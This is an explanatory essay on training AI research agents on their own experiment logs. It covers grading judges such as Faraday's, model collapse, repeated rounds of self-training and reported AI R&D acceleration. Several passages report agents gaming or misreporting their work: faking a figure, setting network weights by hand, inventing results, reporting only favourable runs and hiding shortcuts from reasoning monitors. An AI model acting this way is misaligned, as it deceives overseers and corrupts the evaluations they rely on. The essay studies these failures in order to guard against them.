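The usual remedy is to choose the best experiment by its validation score and label the run with a held-out score. But held-out scores also become less reliable as the data are reused. If a developer labels thousands of runs with the same hidden photographs and trains on the highest-scoring runs, the model gradually learns to make choices that score well on those particular photographs. The final evaluation then needs data that played no part in training.

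### From small experiments to large ones

A score can also be accurate for a small experiment but misleading about a larger one. Distorting the images more heavily might help a leaf classifier trained on 500 photographs but do nothing for one trained on 500,000.

Most of the tasks in Scientist World are small versions of published experiments. Building the median task took less than half a GPU-hour. Lu and colleagues told the builder agents to shrink each experiment without changing its procedure, and to check that the paper's method still had a real advantage over simple baselines. The method beat the paper's baselines on 82% of the tasks, and some of the remaining tasks had no baseline that the agents could rebuild. So a published method usually keeps its advantage when the experiment shrinks. An agent's discovery in a small experiment also has to hold in a large one, which is harder to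 test because the large experiment takes more compute.

A check that needs less compute is to test each promising change on datasets of several sizes, which takes a few extra runs per change. If a change gains 6 points with 1,000 photographs, 4 with 4,000 and 2 with 16,000, it will probably gain nothing with 64,000. Developers could leave changes whose advantage shrinks like this out of the agent's training data.

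### Leaks, inventions and selective reporting

Agents can also get good scores illegitimately, by using leaked test data, choosing a flattering metric, reporting only the experiments that worked or inventing results. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes tests by Luo and colleagues in which checking the logs and code exposed leakage, misuse of metrics and selection after the fact far better than checking the finished paper did. A paper may present one successful experiment and omit the other thirty-nine attempts in the log. Anyone who labels runs should therefore grade the log and the code.

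People also select results. Fujimura points out that the team behind the second version of the AI Scientist chose the most promising outputs to submit to a workshop. A collection of papers chosen this way would make the system's usual output look better than it is.

Fujimura's own system tries to prevent this by reporting every run. The research agent has to save its plans before the experiments that use them, and can add to its records but not rewrite them. A reviewer agent from another model family then recomputes the study from the records. In five consecutive runs, the reviewer was able to recompute every first draft, and the problems it found were in how the agent had interpreted its results. Recomputing therefore catches invented numbers but not bad reasoning about real ones. (The reporting wasn't perfectly clean either. Fujimura decided to count a pilot run after seeing three of the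 later results, and disclosed this.)

Scientist World relies mainly on hidden data to catch cheating. Only 8% of the runs that started from the paper's method, and 5% of the others, gained on the visible data but lost on the hidden data. If every method were useless and luck on the two sets were independent, about 25% of runs would show that pattern. But either cheating or bad luck can produce the pattern, and the check misses any trick that raises both scores, such as training on a public dataset that contains both sets of answers.

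The choice of score for the label also matters. The rank correlation between visible and hidden scores was 0.57 for runs that started from the paper's method and 0.69 for the rest. A filter that used visible scores would therefore often rank two attempts in the wrong order, even if no agent cheated.

An agent can propose a good idea but give a false account of how it tested the idea, so hidden data don't protect against invented results in its reasoning. Lu and colleagues therefore deleted invented results from their fine-tuning examples, removed the identifiers of computing jobs, and reworded claims about experiments as conceptual arguments.

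### Shortcuts that the log doesn't mention

Logs are better evidence than papers only as long as agents write down what they are doing, and training can discourage that. If a developer lowers the reward whenever a model's written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them. The second may be easier to learn because the shortcut still raises the score. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

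A developer could cause the same problem by filtering logs. Suppose an agent mentions 90 of every 100 shortcuts it takes, and the developer deletes every run in which it admits to one. The 10 shortcuts left in the training data would all be examples of taking one without mentioning it.

It would be safer to look for shortcuts in the code, commands and files, and to remove the runs that contain them whether or not the agent mentions them. This takes more work, and some shortcuts will be hard to spot without the agent's explanation. But the damage from hidden shortcuts lasts longer than one training run, because the trained model's logs may become training data for the next model.

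### Training Faraday without a score

For some research tasks, no formula can calculate a score. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday on one such task, recreating the figures in published papers. Faraday is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. It decides what to investigate and delegates much of the coding to Codex, which runs on a far larger model, GPT-5.5.

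The team made 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its scientific uses. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out. It has an hour and one seventh of a GPU to run the experiment and draw the figure. When the original experiment is too large, the agent has to design a smaller one that tests the same claim. The team trained the agent on the 242 tasks from machine learning papers and held out the 68 from papers that apply AI to science.

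Rewarding an agent for matching a paper's original figure would work poorly, because a figure is easy to fake. In one task, agents had to reproduce a paper's finding that a network could learn to produce precisely timed signals. When training didn't work, GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the right answer through its starting values and extra training objectives, then picked a saved version that looked good. Faraday's coding assistant also tried to cheat, by setting the network's connections by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network.

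The reward therefore comes from a judge, a language model that grades the whole run. For every task, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric, or marking guide, without seeing the original figure. The rubric covers five things:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
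- whether it acted honestly and followed instructions

GPT-5.5 then has ten minutes to examine the run. It can read the log and the code, view the original figure and rerun the program. It scores each rubric item from 0 to 1, and the average is the reward. Faraday never sees the rubric, which makes it harder for Faraday to tailor its work to the grader.

In the later stages of training, the judge graded each run three times, and the training used the average. Each update covered 80 runs, so it required 240 gradings.

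### Credit for each turn

The judge also decides how much each turn contributed to the result. If turn k contains n_k tokens, the judge's weights u_k have to satisfy

Σ_k u_k n_k = Σ_k n_k

Training multiplies the run's GRPO advantage by the weight u_k for the text in turn k. The weights average 1 over the run, so they move credit between turns without changing the total.

GRPO gave every experiment in the leaf run an advantage of +1.6, including experiment 3, which had a bad learning rate. Suppose a judge assigns weights of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 to experiments 3, 8, 9, 10 and 11, which are all equally long. Experiment 3 then has an advantage of 0, the repairs in experiments 8 to 10 stay at +1.6, and experiment 11 rises to +3.2. This weighting avoids the main fault of the rewards in ML-Agent and MLExpert, which would have discouraged the repairs.

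The method helps less when a run scores badly overall. A turn's weight measures how much it mattered, but the whole run's score determines whether the turn is rewarded or penalized. The most important turns in a poor run therefore get the largest penalties, even if they were sensible experiments.

When Falck and colleagues restarted training from a late version of Faraday and gave every turn equal credit, the average reward collapsed after about 50 updates, whereas it kept rising with the judge's weights. This is a single comparison, and Faraday completed its first 489 updates with equal credit and one grading per run. Weighting turns differently may matter most late in training, or the collapse may depend on other settings that changed at about the same time.

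### How good is Faraday's judge?

Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings from 20 researchers who had completed or were working on PhDs. In the first study, 19 of them produced 76 rankings of six runs each. The team compared these with the rubric judge and with a simpler judge that used the same general instructions for every task. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, and (1 + τ)/2 gives the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order:

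| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge, two separate gradings | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simple judge, two separate gradings | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two researchers | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and a researcher | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simple judge and a researcher | 0.15 | 58% |

The rubric judge agreed with a researcher almost as often as another researcher did. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary tasks, because the study used the tasks on which the rubric judge and the other judge disagreed most. When those two judges ordered a pair differently, the researchers agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.109).

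The rubric makes grading more consistent. Averaging three gradings with a rubric left as little noise as averaging eight without one. But the judge's gradings match each other much more often than they match people's, which suggests that many of its errors are the same every time. Averaging doesn't remove those errors, and a model trained on the grades can learn to exploit them.

The other 41 rankings compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only on tasks where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both. Researchers ranked Faraday first in 71% of cases, against 33% by chance. The judge's clear verdicts are therefore usually right, but these rankings don't measure whether people would prefer Faraday on an average task.

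### What Faraday learned

According to the rubric judge, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of its training tasks and 60% of the held-out ones. Its average held-out score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Both models are now well behind the best ones, but the comparison with GPT-5.5 is still informative because Faraday uses GPT-5.5 as its coding assistant. Faraday is much smaller, but it had learned to direct GPT-5.5 better than GPT-5.5 directed itself.

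Rewriting GPT-5.5's prompt did not close the gap. Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise it 24 times using the judge's feedback on earlier runs, but the final prompt worked little better than the original. The untrained Qwen model, with the same scaffold and coding assistant, was the weakest agent in the test, so training clearly changed the model's behaviour.

The main doubt is that GPT-5.5 provided both the training reward and the test scores, so Faraday may have partly learned what GPT-5.5 scores highly. This is a real risk with capable models. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. The human rankings make it unlikely that Faraday's whole advantage comes from fitting its judge, but they covered only its clearest wins.

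Falck and colleagues describe Faraday as a more rigorous scientist than Claude. Its lead on the training tasks came from deeper experiments, better support for the paper's claim and figures closer to the paper's. It only matched Claude on honesty and on following the paper's method.

The judge reads the log when it marks honesty, which could create the same pressure to hide shortcuts as a penalty on written reasoning. An agent could lose marks for admitting to a shortcut that it may have kept by saying nothing. Silence is less likely to work here because the judge can also inspect the code.

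Evidence on larger experiments is limited. On eight tasks with up to eight hours and eight GPUs, Faraday did better than Claude on average and won on five. If the two agents were equally good, Faraday would still win on five or more 36% of the time. The team had not checked the judge against human judgments at this scale.

Replication also gives the judge a published answer to compare with, which original research lacks. But the published answer can be wrong, and then an agent that honestly fails to reproduce it will probably score worse than one that forces the figure to match. Falck and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using well-known papers, and they acknowledge that a larger collection would need judges that can recognise a false result.

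Faraday trained on its own runs, but stronger models wrote the rubrics, graded the runs and did much of the coding. It is therefore an example of a small model learning under the supervision of larger ones rather than bootstrapping itself.

### Judging proposals before anyone runs them

A judge has much less evidence when it sees only a plan. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models, given two AI safety research proposals, could tell which one experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals on a five-point scale, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

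Agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussions. It rose to 68% for revised scores that the researchers were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. Most choices between proposals will be harder than these clear cases.

Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best at other tasks.

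Part of the problem may be how the models judge proposals. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it, and perhaps too little to whether the research would work.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair, since the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the team also announced *TASTE*, doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody ran the proposals, so the labels record what experts expected. If the experts shared a mistaken belief, a model that judged the proposals correctly would lose points.

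Even so, a judge like this would be a poor source of training labels. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over three of its gradings is right only 65% of the time. If the judge makes the same mistakes every time, as Faraday's judge seems to, voting helps even less.

### Which parts of research can a judge label?

Judges are most useful for questions they can answer by checking the files, such as whether the program trained the network or set its answers by hand, whether the agent used test data, and whether the log contains the experiments that the paper reports. Anyone with the code and enough time can answer these questions, and Faraday's results suggest that a model can answer them well enough for its grades to be used in training.

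Evidence that models can design experiments well is also fairly good. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than those in a leading researcher's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention broader analyses contending that AI's taste in experiments now exceeds a human expert baseline. Designing studies and judging them are different skills, although a model that designs them well has a reasonable chance of judging them well.

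If a judge of ideas is swayed by good writing, it will also overrate AI proposals, because they are better written than thought out. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on research published up to 2025. Experts compared some of these with papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so a bonus for novelty would often reward weak ideas.

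One result from Scientist World is much more favourable, but it doesn't contradict *TASTE* because the judge was rating finished work and could see much of the evidence. Lu and colleagues had a language model rate each attempt for creativity, engineering, rigour, significance and depth without seeing its final score. The ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the models' measured performance. However, the judge could read the whole attempt, and one of its five ratings was for how far the agent had improved the result.

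Citations are another possible label for the value of an idea. *TastyBench* used how quickly a paper gains citations, and found that models predicted this badly. The paper suggests that the measure may be flawed, since a paper can attract citations for reasons other than quality. Citations also take months to arrive, and most experiments in an agent's log will never become a paper.

Running an idea is a better way to judge its expected success than asking a judge. Foster and colleagues' models chose between programs much more accurately after five minutes of trial experiments than after reading the code alone. Scientist World already contains many ideas with measured results, and an outcome predictor could learn from these without any expert opinion. Such experiments can't measure whether a question was worth asking, so developers still depend on people for that label, and people agree only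 about half the time before they talk to each other.

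## Can a model keep improving on its own logs, round after round?

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on logs once and then tested it. Bootstrapping repeats the process in rounds. In each round, an agent runs experiments, a filter selects what to train on, and the updated agent runs the next batch. On code and formal proofs, two or three rounds can help, but the gains tend to shrink. The main experiments that train research agents on complete logs stop after the first round.

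### Where the cycle comes from

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named the method expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, where they used it to train a program to play the board game Hex. A neural network suggested moves, and a search that looked several moves ahead used the suggestions to choose better ones. The network then trained on the moves the search chose, and its improved suggestions made the next search stronger.

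Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied a similar cycle to language models in *STaR*. Their model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and they kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer. When the model was wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that would lead there. They fine-tuned the original model on both kinds of reasoning and repeated the process. On a test of common sense, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone.

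Both methods work because selection is more reliable than generation. The search looks further ahead than the network, and Zelikman and colleagues had an answer key. Suppose a share p of an agent's proposals are good, and a filter passes good proposals with probability t and bad ones with probability f. Then

odds that a selected proposal is good = (t / f) × p / (1 − p)

Selection helps only if the test passes a larger share of the changes that help than of those that don't. The test from the previous section passes 80% of the changes that help and 10% of those that don't, so each round of selection multiplies the odds that a proposed change helps by eight. If each new agent reproduced the selected mix exactly, the share of proposed changes that help would go from 10% to 98% in three rounds.

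Research gets harder as the agent improves. Once the leaf agent always starts with a pretrained network and a low learning rate, nearly every run scores about 86%, so a filter that keeps runs above 80% keeps almost all of them. The developer has to raise the threshold to 86%, which far fewer than 10% of proposals will exceed.

Repetition also magnifies rare faults. Suppose 1% of the first agent's proposals are shortcuts that always pass the test, such as training on leaked answers:

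| Rounds of selection | Real improvements | Useless changes | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 6% |
| 3 | 82% | 1% | 16% |
| 10 | 52% | 0% | 48% |

Shortcuts pass the filter more often than real improvements do, so by round ten they make up almost half of the proposals. The filter seems to work very well for the first few rounds, and a developer who checked for shortcuts only in the first round would probably have missed the problem.

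### Model collapse

Repeatedly training on a model's own logs can make it worse if no one selects which logs to use. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a replacement dataset. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

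Rare content disappears first. Suppose an agent tries an unusual idea in 1% of its runs, and each round trains the next agent on 100 new runs. The chance that none of those runs includes the idea is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If none does, the next agent becomes less likely to propose it, and later rounds may have no example left to select. Rewarding the average score can similarly narrow the range of ideas an agent tries, even when every score is accurate.

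Critics replied that few developers would throw away their original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared training only on each round's new data with adding the new data to the old. For linear regression, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds when the data are replaced, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error when they are added. Shumailov and colleagues had also found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original text.

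*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) showed that checking generated examples and selecting which to train on can also prevent the decline, even if the check is imperfect. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) reports that a model can improve its basic training by generating extra text from a fixed amount of human data, without copying a stronger model.

A research group can use both remedies by keeping its old logs and testing results on held-out data. Old logs preserve rare ideas but don't supply new ones, so preventing collapse won't by itself keep an agent improving.

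### What an experiment adds

A model can learn something new about the world by running experiments, but not by studying essays it wrote itself. In experiment 11 on the leaves, the 86% came from running a program on real photographs and was not available to the agent beforehand. If the agent added that pretrained networks suit small datasets, that sentence came from what it had already learned.

Let W be some unknown fact about the world, R the results, M the model and C the comments that the model writes about the results. Then

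I(W; C | R, M) = 0

The comments add no information about the world for someone who already has the results and the model. They can still make the results easier to learn from, as they seem to have done for Light and colleagues' coding agents.

The amount of new information also depends on how much of each run's result the training uses. If one run in ten succeeds, a pass-or-fail label carries at most 0.47 bits on average, and this limit falls to 0.08 bits if one in a hundred succeeds. The scores, error messages and training curves contain more information, which is one reason to train a model to predict them in addition to using them to filter runs.

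A model that comments on its own work without measuring the results can keep revising indefinitely without improving. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes GPT-4o repeatedly rewriting its own instructions. About 30% of the distinct words were new each time, while the length settled at 200 to 300 words. GPT-4o called one rewrite a "significant improvement" in areas such as empathy and cultural insight, but it had mostly swapped adjectives and section labels. No training took place, but a model trained on such a record would learn to report improvements it hadn't made.

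In research logs, the measurements from a fifth round are still new evidence, but the explanations come from a model that has already trained on four rounds of its own explanations. Each round could make the model more confident in a false explanation. One safeguard would be to train on an explanation only if it led to a prediction that a later experiment confirmed.

### Two or three good rounds

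Most evidence on repeated rounds comes from tasks that a program can check. *MedAgentGym* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write code for analysing biomedical data, starting with 1,000 of the model's own successful attempts. It then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two attempts, to 4,298 pairs of the model's right and wrong answers, and later repeated this step. The model improved at every stage, but by less each time.

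*ImProver 2* (2026) describes a similar cycle for a model that rewrites formal mathematical proofs to simplify them. The model's scores peaked after the second round on one measure of simplicity, and after the third on two others, length and modularity. In later rounds, the model stopped improving or got worse. By then it had learned the most common ways to simplify a proof, and the remaining examples were narrower and noisier.

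The number of rounds can overstate how often a model was trained on its own output. *AuXSpec* (2026) used three rounds of expert iteration to train Qwen3.8-27B to write formal descriptions of what programs should do. The first two rounds sampled from the same model, so only the third used a model trained on earlier rounds. The share of attempts that passed went from 43% to 33% to 45%, but the problems changed between rounds and the last round allowed twice as many repairs, so these figures don't show whether the model improved.

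Earlier results are just as mixed. Pourcel and colleagues' puzzle-solving models improved over four rounds, but Qwen2.5-Coder did worse when its training data included its own successes as well as its teacher's.

A model's gains inevitably level off somewhat when the tasks stay the same, because after a few rounds it already solves the easy ones reliably and still has no successful runs on the hardest. Combining methods might help it get further. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes EvolveSearch, a system that alternates between exploring with reinforcement learning and using SFT on the best and most varied runs found that way. New tasks would also help, if they are only slightly harder than the ones the model can already solve.

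### One round for research agents

Two recent projects have trained agents on a task close to self-improvement. Both use PostTrainBench, in which an agent gets one GPU and ten hours to make a small language model better at a benchmark.

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 281 tasks of this kind and collected logs of leading models working on them. Even these models often made mistakes such as trying one training recipe after another without looking at what the trained model got wrong. The researchers therefore gave them extra instructions while collecting the logs, then removed runs that still had these mistakes or did not improve the small model.

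Training on 324 of the remaining sessions raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score from 13.08 to 29.95, about the same as GLM-5.2's 29.52 in the same tests. The tests didn't include the extra instructions, so the model had probably learned some of the researchers' advice along with the teachers' skill. A group could do the same with a model's own logs, but people would still supply part of the skill.

*RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) started with a much stronger agent, GLM-5.3, and used 350 logs in which the small model had closed more than half of the gap between its original version and its developer's instruction-trained version. Training on the complete logs raised GLM-5.3's score from 36.56 to 45.61.

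They then had GLM-5.3 vote three times on the quality of each decision in the logs, and masked every message linked to a poor one. This raised the score to 48.24. GLM-5.3 judged only about 8% of the decisions poor, but messages often involved several decisions, so masking removed about a quarter of the text that the model would otherwise have learned to write. Training on the unmasked logs had already produced more than three quarters of the total gain. GLM-5.3 partly taught itself by choosing which decisions to copy, but this is full bootstrapping only to the extent that it also ran the logged experiments.

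The next step is to have one of these trained agents produce the logs for a second round of training. A good test would also include a control model trained on the same number of logs, all from the original agent. If the model trained over several rounds did no better than the control, the extra data would explain the gain, and there would be no sign that improvement in one round leads to more in the next. The test would need at least three rounds, because the first can improve a model only by removing bad habits.

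Reinforcement learning already repeats the cycle in smaller steps. Si and colleagues' agent went through 68 rounds of pretraining ideas. Its average reward rose, but its best reward showed no clear trend. This is the closest published experiment so far to long-run bootstrapping of research ideas, and it gives little reason to expect steady discovery.

### Rounds that change only the scaffold

Agents can also improve their own software while the underlying model stays fixed. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an agent rewrite the code of AIDE, the tree-search scaffold. The system tested each rewrite on a set of research tasks and kept it only if it beat the best previous version on held-out scores. In eight days the agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. A version that people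 had developed over two years scored 0.749.

Seven successive improvements sounds like strong evidence, but the best of many noisy scores will rise by chance. If all 100 versions had been equally good, with independent random errors in their scores, the sequence would still set

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

new records on average. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites. The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the selection, where the final version matched or beat the human-built one. On two of these, though, the version from step 47 did better than the final one from step 85.

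For improvement to speed up, a better research agent would also have to be better at improving research agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by having one of the discovered agents propose the rewrites. It found further improvements, but the results were too noisy to show that it was better at finding them than the human-built agent.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) comes closer to using logs. Its agent turned notes from 16 runs into four pieces of advice for later runs, such as not repeating searches already covered in earlier notes. The advice raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.927 to 0.944, but doubled the cost by making the agent run more experiments. On the held-out tasks, the agent had perfect scores with and without the advice. The system's own check rejected the change.

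Gains also shrink with more rounds of revision within a single task. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a coding agent using Claude Sonnet revised its fixes for 55 software problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 over successive revisions. If each gain stayed at about 43% of the one before, all further revisions together would add only 0.022. Some slowing is expected because the easy problems drop out early.

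Developers also need to save the intermediate versions. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) tested agents that repeatedly revised the training data for another model. In 23 settings the agents continued after reaching their best score. Their last attempt was worse than their best in 18 of those settings and tied it in the other five. A cycle that always trained on the latest version's logs would often start from a weaker agent than necessary.

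### What the laboratories disclose

Leading laboratories presumably have far more research logs than the public collections, but their published statements don't make clear whether they train models on those logs. When Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, it discussed the causes of a large jump in ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but withheld the details. The statement is about who made the advances, so it doesn't show whether the training data included agents' logs.

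*MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that trains a model with 0.3 billion parameters, sorts its wrong answers into categories, and has other agents write new examples to correct them. This is a cycle of self-improvement in a broad sense, but the new data come from the small model's mistakes rather than from the agent's log of its research.

If training on logs worked very well, a laboratory would have a commercial reason not to disclose it, so a lack of public reports is weak evidence either way.

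### A hundred thousand small experiments a day

If agents can learn from their own logs, the shortage of human records of research matters much less. At Scientist World's average of 25 experiments per 5.4-hour attempt, 1,000 agents working around the clock would run

1,000 × 25 × 24 / 5.4 ≈ 111,000 experiments a day

Even if every attempt used its full allowance of 30 GPU-hours, this would need only about 5,600 GPUs. Every experiment would come with code, a measured result and the agent's reasoning. Lu and colleagues suggest that AI systems that invent new AI could set off a chain reaction in which each gain speeds up the next.

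None of those 111,000 experiments would be a frontier-scale training run. If a laboratory could afford ten such runs a year, it would get only ten results a year about what changes at the largest scale, even while the small agents produced ten results every eight seconds. Someone has to pay for large experiments to find out which small results carry over to that scale.

Scientist World also covers the kinds of research that are easiest to score. Lu and colleagues started with 124,816 papers. They removed the weaker ones and those that mainly offered a theory, a benchmark, a dataset or a single finding, which left 21,354. They then chose 1,000 of those, favouring papers whose experiments needed little computing.

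The supply of new questions is another limit. By their count, about 1,500 suitable papers appear each month, or 50 a day. The 1,000 agents would make about 4,400 attempts a day, or almost 90 for every new paper. The agents would generate their own research logs, but most of the problems would still come from other people's papers unless the agents also learned to pose good ones.

Commercial research is often slower and harder to score. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes agents that improved the ranking models in a large recommendation system. The first version kept 15 of 107 changes, but each result took hours, and gains on the offline measure did not reliably carry over to real users. A redesigned version ran experiments in parallel and tested 1,097 changes over 131 rounds. Parallel experiments produce more results in the same time, but they don't make the offline measure a better predictor of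 gains with real users.

The measure also does not determine which direction to pursue. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that agents without outside guidance tend to settle into small refinements of their current best design, which fits the evidence that agents rarely change their approach. In the paper's own system, for robot navigation, a model of one researcher's taste chooses the direction. The newest models may need less guidance.

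The argument for abundance is therefore strongest for coding, debugging and tuning, where small experiments are realistic practice. It is much weaker for choosing research questions and predicting what will work at large scale. Research could still become much faster if agents handled the small experiments and people made the remaining decisions.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

Some evidence suggests that model improvement has already sped up. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that a combined benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

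In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that figure is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. But METR does not show that training on logs is the cause. It gives no separate figures for the stages of model training, and it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. METR also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

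Ordinary help with programming could explain much of the speed-up, and agents can give that help even if nobody trains on their logs. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the estimate.

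More money for computing could also create a feedback loop. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Lorica adds that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

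Others expect the pace to keep rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, may be less than a year away. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the detailed analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

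These forecasts don't depend on agents learning from their own logs, so even if they come true, the value of the logs will remain uncertain. A laboratory could measure it by training two copies of a model with the same method and compute, adding research logs to only one copy's data, and comparing how well the two do new research.
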